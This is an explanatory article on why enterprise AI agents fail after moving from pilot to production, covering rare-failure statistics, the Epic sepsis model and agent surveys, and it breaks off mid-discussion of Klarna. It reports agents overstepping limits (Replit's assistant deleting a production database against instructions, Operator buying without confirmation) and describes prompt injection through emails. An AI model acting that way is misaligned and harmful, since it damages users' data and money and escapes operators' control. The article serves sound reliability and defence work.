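# What breaks when enterprise AI agents move from pilot to production

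## What changes between a pilot and production

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and tools to carry out a task in several steps. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, check it against the policy, send the money and write to the customer. Companies usually try an agent first in a pilot, a limited trial with chosen users, tasks and data, which the team that built the agent watches closely. If the pilot goes well, they move the agent into production, which means regular use on live systems with real users and consequences.

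Some agents do well in internal tests and then fail in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists three examples. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Careless testing may explain such failures, but a careful pilot can also miss a failure that is too rare to appear in a small sample, has a cause absent from the pilot, or develops only over time.

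Suppose an online furniture shop builds a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $50. Most agents now in use run only a few steps before a person intervenes, but this one finishes ordinary requests alone. In a two-week pilot, it handles 500 tasks for customers the shop picked. It works on a copy of the order database, and someone on the team reads every transcript. Nothing goes wrong. The shop then connects the agent to its public inbox, where it handles 10,000 tasks a day.

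### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose the agent has a fault that sends a refund to the wrong customer in 1 of every 2,000 tasks. Each task then has a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of going right, and the chance that all 500 pilot tasks go right is

(1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 0.78.

The fault has only about a 22% chance of appearing at all during the pilot. In production it causes an average of five wrong refunds a day, and only about one day in 150 would pass without any. The increase comes from the agent doing more work, not from it performing worse.

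The shop does not know the true failure rate, but it can use the clean pilot to work out which rates it cannot yet exclude. Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has so far gone without a particular complication. For such cases, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Under this rule, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from finding the rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the answer is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. For 500 clean tasks the limit is 0.6%, so at 10,000 tasks a day the pilot is compatible with 60 failures a day.

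The shop should treat 60 failures a day as an upper bound rather than a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not happened yet, warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. An analyst who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next task at 1 in 502, or about 20 failures a day. The raw pilot average is zero. All three numbers come from the same 500 tasks, so a pilot of that size leaves the daily number of failures very uncertain.

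Samples of about this size are common. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users and a full test run of roughly 520 questions. They found that 200 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full run's score to within about one percentage point on average. That is accurate enough to track an agent's average score from one version to the next, but a fault in 1 of 2,000 tasks moves the score by only a twentieth of a point, well within the estimate's error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the chance of missing a rare failure with AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a model. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries would get through all 520 prompts without one 59.4% of the time.

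A larger pilot does help here, and the gain is easy to calculate.

| Clean pilot tasks | Chance of seeing a 1-in-2,000 fault | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 0.6% | 60 |
| 2,000 | 63% | 0.15% | 15 |
| 6,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 0.01% | 1 |

These figures assume independent tasks, but pilot tasks often resemble one another. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar tasks and ρ is the correlation of results within a group. If the shop's 500 tasks were really 50 kinds of request with ten near-copies each, and ρ were 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 263 independent tasks. The ceiling would rise from 60 failures a day to roughly 114. Close supervision can also make the agent look more reliable than it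 is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that if a reviewer rejects bad actions before they take effect, the clean record may reflect the reviewer's performance rather than the agent's.

Most pilots reveal some failures, and after fixing them the team wants to know how many other kinds are still to come. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure nobody has seen, much as an ecologist might estimate the chance of finding an undiscovered species. On recorded sessions of real coding agents, their method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to put that probability below 10% with 95% confidence. The result covers only how often new kinds of failure occur, not how serious they are, so a refund to the wrong person counts the same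 as a deleted database.

Researchers have tried to estimate rare failures from small samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, including questions that usually produced a safe one, and then extrapolated from the riskiest questions. Forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their tests on misuse. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searched step by step through increasingly extreme outputs and could estimate some rare behaviours from as few as 200 evaluations, though for artificial prompts, not live traffic. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also require the test questions and the later questions to come from the same source, a condition that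 a pilot with hand-picked customers does not meet.

### Causes that the pilot leaves out

Anyone can write to the shop's public inbox, so the agent now reads untrusted input, meaning text or files that someone outside the organisation could have written. This allows prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions placed in that input as if its user had given them. A stranger might email a complaint about a table and add a line telling the agent to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, an account of an industry briefing, explains that the attack can work because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Nobody sent such an email during the pilot, and another 5,000 tasks from the same friendly customers would not have produced one.

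The usual rate of a rare failure also doesn't predict how often an attacker can cause it. The wrong-refund fault occurs at a steady rate, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it a thousand times the same afternoon.

The agent's credentials change too. It acts through an access token, a digital key that lets software use a system without a person logging in. During the pilot the token opened a copy of the order database, and in production it opens the real one. A mistaken deletion that took the team a few minutes to fix in the pilot would now lose customers' orders, even with no attacker involved. The briefing that Help Net Security describes warns of this kind of damage from agents with too much access. Only 21% of executives in its figures reported a complete view of their agents' permissions, tool use or data access. The standard defence is least privilege, the rule that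 a program gets only the permissions its task needs. If the token cannot read other customers' records, the agent cannot retrieve them for the stranger who emailed about the table, however persuasive the email is.

Honest customers can also send things that the pilot never included, such as photographs of broken chair legs, messages in Portuguese, or a forwarded thread with three order numbers in it. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives in use. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two sets of inputs, a clean test result puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use, because the failures may occur in tasks that are rare in the test but make up most of real use.

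Statisticians can correct for a shift they understand. Li and colleagues weight each test result by how common that kind of task is in production compared with the test. If forwarded threads make up 2% of the pilot and 10% of the public inbox, each one counts five times. The method works only if those shares are known and the weights stay below some limit. It can't correct for a kind of email that never appeared in the pilot, because no finite weight can make up for the missing results.

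A team can deliberately introduce the missing cause by writing hostile emails and sending them to the agent. This can be far more efficient than adding ordinary tasks. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a category where harm occurs once in 1,000 tries.

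Simulated tests cover only the situations that testers think to include. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes tests with 108 simulated customer scenarios and acknowledges that the development team wrote them all, so they may not represent what real users do. *CARE* (2026), on a customer-service agent already in production, reports that its developers have not yet measured how closely their simulated customers match real ones. Such simulations may still find many faults, but neither team can yet say how well its simulated failure rate predicts the real one.

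### Failures that develop over time

After six months, the furniture shop has raised its agent's refund limit from $50 to $400 because customers disliked waiting for a person. The agent also has a second token for the warehouse and a third for the mailing list, and nobody has revoked the ones it no longer needs. The employee who read every transcript during the pilot now reads a few on Fridays. Each change made sense at the time, but together they mean that a misread email that might have cost the shop $50 in the first week can now lead the agent to cancel a delivery or email every subscriber, and employees are less likely to notice.

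Running 5,000 tasks in the same two weeks would not have shown any of this, since the permissions would have been just as narrow and the readers just as attentive. A longer pilot would catch only the changes that happened before it ended. Li and colleagues note that if the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials carry no information about the next one. Their own guarantee depends on a fixed mix of tasks, where the chance of meeting a new kind of failure can only fall as testers discover more kinds. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that data from beta tests, which are early releases to a small group of users, partly correct for a difference in inputs but not for change over time.

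### Testing before, during and after release

Offline evaluation means testing an agent on a fixed set of tasks before release. No customer suffers if the agent fails, so a team can include hostile emails, deliberately broken tools and any other causes of failure it has thought of that were absent from the pilot. The task sets tend to be small. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is sound advice early in development, when most changes have large effects, but by the rule of three, even 50 tasks without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%.

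In a shadow deployment, the agent runs on live inputs but nobody uses its outputs. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes the general software version, in which a new system receives the same traffic as the current one and engineers collect its responses without returning them to users. At the furniture shop, the agent would process all 10,000 real emails a day, including those from strangers, while human staff continued to answer them. A single day without failures would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about three a day. Shadow deployment is therefore good at catching rare failures. It also exposes the agent to causes of failure that were missing from the pilot, but only those that arrive by email.

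Someone still has to check the results. In the coding-agent experiment, Li and colleagues let an automated judge label most sessions, which cut the number of fully checked labels from 3,045 to 896 on average but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. Shadow runs also become less realistic as a task goes on. If the agent decides to issue a refund, for example, the refund never happens, so the agent never sees its effect, and the customer replies to the human's message instead of the agent's.

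A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new system and compares the results before expanding. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a fault that breaks 20% of requests. If the new version serves 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. The agent has live credentials and real customers, so causes of failure that a shadow run leaves out can take effect, but on a smaller scale. Rare failures take longer to appear. Five per cent of the furniture shop's traffic is 500 tasks a day, as many as the whole pilot, and at that rate the wrong-refund fault would appear about once every four days. Yet *Canary Release*, an article on the practice in ordinary software, gives minutes or hours as the expected length of a rollout. In one hour the shop's agent would handle about twenty tasks. A canary release that short will catch little besides gross faults, and it will end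 long before permissions widen or attention slips.

The remaining method, online evaluation, scores an agent's behaviour on live traffic. Teams use it during a canary release, and if they continue it afterwards, it is the only one of these methods that can follow an agent as it changes. The drawback, as Anthropic notes of production monitoring, is that problems reach users before the team knows about them.

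Teams can also lose this view without meaning to. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the example of a support agent. The offline test scores whether a reply resolves the request under company policy, but the result that matters is whether the customer's problem is solved without a transfer to a human or a second contact within seven days. Once a team releases changes on the offline score alone, it stops collecting the live results that would show if the score no longer matched that outcome. Schultzberg proposes running live experiments on a random sample of those changes anyway.

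Even good online scores cover only what the agent does. A warehouse token it has never used doesn't appear in the transcripts, so the shop has to keep a separate list of what the agent could do and check it as the agent's permissions grow.

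## A hospital warning model that did worse outside its developer's tests

Hospitals had software that did worse in live use than in tests before companies had AI agents to deploy. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of more than half of US hospitals and health systems, offered a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to find cases sooner. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Every 15 minutes the model scores a patient's record from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert if the score reaches the hospital's threshold.

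Hundreds of US hospitals had the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a study of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that they described the study as the first independent validation. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's own health system between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It caught 843 cases and gave false alarms in more than 6,000 other hospitalizations, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis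 Prediction Model* reports that if staff had rechecked patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

### Why the two accuracy figures differed

Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. At Michigan, the model ranked about 63 of every 100 such pairs correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients falsely flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUC therefore does not depend on the threshold a hospital chooses, and a ward cannot use it to predict how many alerts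 to expect.

Epic objected to the threshold. In a reply quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that a score of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the missed cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range. Epic also pointed to 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. The model could have helped these patients most, but there was only one of them for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

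How each side defined success better explains the different results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Singh, who accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

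*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked this on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. It used the same model and patients throughout and changed only which scores it counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
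| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's AUC of 0.87 came largely from scores that arrived too late to help. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and antibiotics were among the model's inputs. Part of the drop occurred because records contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, but only from 0.60 to 0.51.

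### Other hospitals and a revised model

The original model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell from other problems in very sick patients.

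A public health system in Houston started using the model in December 2022, about eighteen months after the Michigan study. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined the 145,885 encounters in the system's two emergency departments over the following year. Within a six-hour window, the alerts caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Clinicians saw the alerts, and some may have ordered antibiotics in response, which would have affected both the scores and the count of sepsis cases.

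Patients can also change while the model stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but nurses still had to deal with all of them. At Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the system in April 2020. This is an example of a rollback, which means withdrawing a deployed system or returning to an earlier version.

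In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. The revised model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 now fell within the measured range. The AUC stayed at 0.80 or above when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. Hospitals still could not copy one another's thresholds, because catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using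 the original model.

Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, ran the revised model as a shadow deployment. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. They caution that good scores in a shadow deployment do not necessarily lead to better care. Epic had cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the original model to fewer sepsis deaths. Dutta and colleagues consider that study prone to bias because it identified sepsis cases by billing code, and greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the count.

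A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its alerts. The usual method gives each hospital stay one result, based on its highest relevant score, but staff see alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. Tufts used the general version without local retraining, while the four health systems that had retrained the model got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on individual predictions with a 12-hour horizon, so the gap between the two methods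 may be smaller elsewhere.

### Models with equal scores can behave differently

Epic's original model had learned from signs of treatment that were common in its data but came too late to be useful. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of mismatch a structural failure and gives the example of a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Any model trained on such images can fit them better by using the marks.

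The paper is mainly about a different problem, underspecification, which can arise even when the test data suit the task. The same training process can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere, so a team can't tell from the score which of these models it has.

D'Amour and colleagues trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. On the standard test, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on the pixelated images, so choosing the top scorer would not have guaranteed getting the model that handled pixelation best.

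They found a similar pattern in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test. Two of the models estimated risk almost equally well on photographs from the four familiar cameras, but the quality of their estimates clearly differed on those from the new camera.

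These were classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents, but teams releasing agent updates face the same problem. A new version of the furniture shop's agent could match the old one on 200 test questions and still treat a forwarded email thread differently. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. A team could run the same awkward emails through both versions and compare their actions one by one, even when the average scores agree.

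### Staged releases and tired staff

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers about how they deploy, monitor and maintain machine learning systems, a practice known as MLOps. The engineers worked on products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial software. At many of their organizations, a model first has to pass an offline evaluation. It then serves about 1% of traffic, and the team evaluates it again before giving it more. One engineer said the whole process takes several months, far longer than an ordinary canary release. Several also reported that improvements tend to shrink at the later stages.

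The engineers keep their offline tests up to date by adding failures from live use and checking that important groups of users are well represented. When a live model has problems, they often switch to an older or simpler version and investigate afterwards. The interviews describe what experienced teams do, but they don't measure how many failures each step prevents.

Many teams also keep an engineer on call to respond to problems, which depends on people taking alerts seriously. As on a hospital ward, people pay less attention to alerts as false alarms accumulate, a problem known as alert fatigue. When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the furniture shop's monitor flags 80% of wrong refunds and only 2% of correctly handled tasks. If five of 10,000 daily tasks are wrong refunds, it raises about 204 alerts a day, of which four are real.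 An employee who has to read fifty harmless transcripts for each real fault will probably start to skim. Requiring stronger evidence for an alert would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more wrong refunds.

### From alerts to actions

The hospital evidence gives an agent team good reason to test on its own traffic and to check what information the test contains. If the shop built a test set from old emails that employees had already labelled "refund approved", an agent could score well by reading the labels, much as Epic's model picked up the doctors' suspicions, and then do badly on new emails without labels.

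Unlike the shop's agent, the sepsis model only raised alerts, and clinicians decided what to do. Of the patients it missed at Michigan, 60% still received antibiotics in time because staff had noticed the problem themselves. When the shop's agent misreads an email, the money leaves the account. The shop could make an employee approve every refund, but people who approve an agent's actions can tire as well.

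Hospitals can also check past performance more easily, by comparing stored scores with what later happened to each patient. A team that replays old emails to a new agent faces the same limit as in a shadow run, because the customers were replying to a human employee.

The sepsis model also did not face an attacker. Its errors came from the data, the patients and the hospital's routines, so a hospital that tests it on last year's admissions can expect similar accuracy until one of those changes. For the furniture shop, a test on last year's emails is a less reliable guide, because a stranger can keep rewriting a message until the agent follows its instructions.

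## What surveys say about how deployed agents are tested and withdrawn

Researchers could check the sepsis model because hospitals record what happens to each patient. Companies rarely publish similar records for their agents, so most public evidence on how they test and withdraw agents comes from surveys. University researchers led one of the main surveys, and companies with products to sell ran or paid for most of the others.

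### How teams test their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all collected between April and November 2025. Its main survey results use the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot, both of which the paper counts as "deployed". Six of the 20 interviewed teams were also still running pilots. The study therefore can't show how testing changes when an agent moves from pilot to production.

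Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies.

| Finding | Answers behind it |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey responses |
| 74% of agents rely on people to check their outputs | 31 survey responses |
| 52% use a language model as a judge | 31 survey responses |
| 75% of teams use no benchmark set | 20 interviews |
| 38% rank technical performance, including reliability, as their biggest challenge | 29 survey responses |

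The 74% represents 23 of the 31 respondents who answered. If they were a random sample of everyone with a deployed agent, the true share could plausibly be from 57% to 86%, but the sample was not random. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network and found survey respondents through events for agent builders, an online course and social media. They offer the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also set out to study successful systems, so the sample probably includes few teams that gave up on an agent.

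A benchmark set here means a collection of chosen tasks with expected outputs, which most offline evaluations require. The 15 teams without one relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one built its set from scratch with experts' answers, and four adapted existing material, such as logs and support tickets.

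Several teams had practical reasons for not using test sets. Regulated industries have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that customizes its agent for every client can't reuse one client's test for the next. A team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals may learn the right answer only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval comes late.

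The lack of a fixed test matters most when an agent's model or instructions change. Some teams found that a newer model broke an agent that had worked well, and one had to keep an older model running alongside its replacement. Instructions also tend to grow as teams add exceptions and policy rules. Of 33 surveyed agents, 12% had instructions longer than 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words. A pilot that tested the first, shorter version provides little evidence about how the agent handles rules added later, and without a benchmark set the team has no quick way to repeat the old tests.

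People do much of the checking instead. During development, experts judge the agent's answers. In production, the agent often suggests an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers. Two of these teams sent experts the responses that the judge scored with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest, which can catch errors the judge made with high confidence. These checks depend on reviewers staying attentive, but usage data from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, show that human approval weakens with use.

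The interviewed teams said they put correctness before security, which they handled mainly by limiting what the agent could do. Some agents had read-only access, and others worked in an isolated copy of the system until their changes passed a set of checks. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. Many companies also gave agents to their own employees first, because employees can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents, and external customers were the main users of 40%.

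Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting a database, but a prompt injection could still make it reveal what it has read. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. The protection also ends when a team adds write access, and a good read-only pilot provides no evidence of how the agent will use that access.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* covers more people in less detail. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, received 1,340 responses to a public survey in November and December 2025. Among respondents' organizations, 52.4% ran offline evaluations and 37.3% ran online evaluations. In LangChain's earlier survey, *State of AI Agents*, the figures were 39.8% and 32.5%, so testing before release appears to have spread faster than scoring live behaviour. However, different volunteers answered each survey, which may account for part of the change.

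Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some way of recording what their agents did, but 44.8% ran online evaluations and 22.8% ran no evaluations at all. At least 49% therefore recorded live behaviour without scoring it. The furniture shop could use such records to investigate a wrong refund after a customer complained, but it would probably never find the wrong refunds that customers didn't report.

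The gap between LangChain's 52.4% and the 25% of interviewed teams that had a benchmark set may partly reflect differences in what the two studies counted as a test. The samples were also limited. The interviews covered only 20 teams, while 63% of LangChain's respondents worked in technology and 49% worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. Neither figure measures how good the tests were. Someone who once tried 20 questions and someone who runs 1,000 tasks after every change could both report an offline evaluation, and neither would necessarily have run one workflow as many times as some newer qualification tests require.

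Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a survey of engineering leaders, found that only 5% named accurate tool calling as a top technical challenge. A tool call is the step in which an agent acts, for example by sending a refund. Cleanlab, a software company, concludes that teams are still focusing on the surface quality of responses, but the result could also mean that tool calls already work well. Asking teams about their biggest challenges can't show which explanation is right, because a team that has never tested its agent's tool calls may be unaware of problems with them.

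### How many companies have withdrawn an agent

The most quoted figure on withdrawals comes from Sinch, which sells messaging, voice and email services to businesses. Sinch (2026) announced in May that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI customer communications agent because of a governance failure. The survey, from the start of 2026, covered 2,527 directors, vice-presidents and top executives in ten countries, all at organizations with at least 1,000 employees.

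Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the 74% as a share of organizations that had reached production, not of all 2,527 respondents. According to Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 62% of respondents, or about 1,570, had an agent live. The 74% is therefore about 1,160 respondents, or 46% of the whole sample. The share among all large companies would probably be lower still, because the survey excluded organizations with no plans to use AI in customer communications (Sinch, *About “The AI Production Paradox” research*, 2026).

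The figure also counts companies, not agents. Sinch asked whether a deployed agent had ever been rolled back or shut down, so a company with one withdrawn agent and nine good ones would answer yes. TechRadar's *'The most advanced organizations aren’t failing less; they’re seeing failures sooner'* makes this clear by writing of "at least one" agent. Suppose every company had deployed five agents, each with a 24% chance of withdrawal. If those chances were independent, the share of companies with at least one withdrawal would be

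1 − 0.76^5 ≈ 0.75.

A survey could therefore get a result close to Sinch's even if more than three-quarters of agents had stayed in use. A company would also give the same answer whether it went back to the previous week's version for an afternoon or closed its service for good.

The percentages in Sinch's chart of causes need a similar correction because they are shares of everyone with a live agent, including those who reported no withdrawal. Dividing them by 74% gives each cause's share among respondents who had withdrawn an agent.

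| Cause cited | Share of respondents with live agents | Share of those reporting a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal or customer data | 31% | 42% |
| False statements or risk to the brand | 22% | 30% |
| Inability to trace what the agent did | 16% | 22% |
| Another governance reason | 4% | 5% |

Sinch itself confuses the two when it writes that companies could not fully diagnose 16% of rollbacks. On its own chart, the share is about 22%.

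Data exposure is the leading cause, which fits the concern about agents with read-only access to confidential records. But the category doesn't show how the data got out. An attacker might have used prompt injection, the agent might have had access to too many records, or an ordinary software fault might have mixed up two customers. Each would need a different test during the pilot. The survey also leaves out withdrawals for other reasons, such as high costs or customers who disliked the agent.

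Greg Carlucci of the research firm Gartner told the trade publication CX Dive that companies can test the questions customers are most likely to ask, but will find some issues only once the agent is live. He saw the high number of rollbacks as almost a good sign, because it suggested companies wanted to get their agents right. In the same article, Chuck Gahun of Forrester, another research firm, listed common problems with new agents: poor data, a lack of logs for each step, and wrong answers that lead to more wrong answers. A company could check for missing logs before release, which would directly address the third cause in the table.

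### Why companies with mature safeguards reported more withdrawals

Among respondents who described their safeguards as fully mature, 81% reported withdrawing an agent. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, gave two explanations in the same press release. One was that governance doesn't fix the problem, since otherwise companies with the most governance would withdraw fewer agents. The other was that these companies monitor their agents better and so see failures sooner.

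A count of withdrawals doesn't measure how often agents fail, because it leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Suppose two companies' agents have 10 and 20 serious failures in a year, and each company notices eight. The companies might withdraw their agents equally often, even though one agent failed twice as often as the other. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to take random transcripts from both companies and count the failures in the same way, including those that nobody had acted on.

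The gap could also have arisen without any difference in how reliable agents are or how closely they are monitored, because companies with mature safeguards may run more agents. In financial services, Sinch found that each step up in maturity made a company twice as likely to be at the most advanced level of deployment. In the earlier example, moving from five agents to six would raise the share of companies with at least one withdrawal from 75% to 81%, even if every agent were as reliable as before. Agents that have been live for longer have also had more time to fail.

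The order of events is also uncertain, because a company might have withdrawn its agent after a data leak and then built the safeguards it now describes as mature. Respondents also judged their own maturity, and 77% of technical leaders reported a withdrawal, compared with 69% of business leaders. That eight-point difference is larger than the gap between 74% and 81%, so a different mix of jobs in the mature group could explain part of that gap.

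Sinch prefers a third explanation, which favours its own products. Its brochure for North America, *The AI Production Paradox*, states, "The problem isn't your AI. It's your comms infrastructure." The main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between respondents' satisfaction with their communications infrastructure and their confidence in deploying AI, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. Both are opinions, and satisfied people may be more confident for many reasons. Sinch also found that 75% of confident respondents had experienced a withdrawal, about the same as everyone else. If confidence doesn't go with fewer withdrawals, the correlation is no reason to expect better infrastructure to prevent them.

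Sinch used an outside panel that recruited respondents without regard to which vendors they used, which reduces the risk of a sample full of Sinch's own customers. Sinch also states that it did not direct the findings. These precautions don't make respondents' memories more accurate or affect which results a sponsor puts in the headline. LangChain has a similar interest, since it sells LangSmith, a product for evaluating agents, and advertises it at the end of its survey report.

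Surveys of this kind are most useful for simple facts that respondents know first-hand, such as whether they run offline tests. They are much less useful for identifying causes. A director at a large company may know that an agent went offline in March but not why it exposed a customer's address, and the survey provides no way to check.

### What Klarna's averages could hide

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced a customer service assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. CX Dive reports that in its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million chats, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service total, and resolved them in less than two minutes on average. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time human agents. According to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, the company expected it to improve profit by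 $40 million that year.

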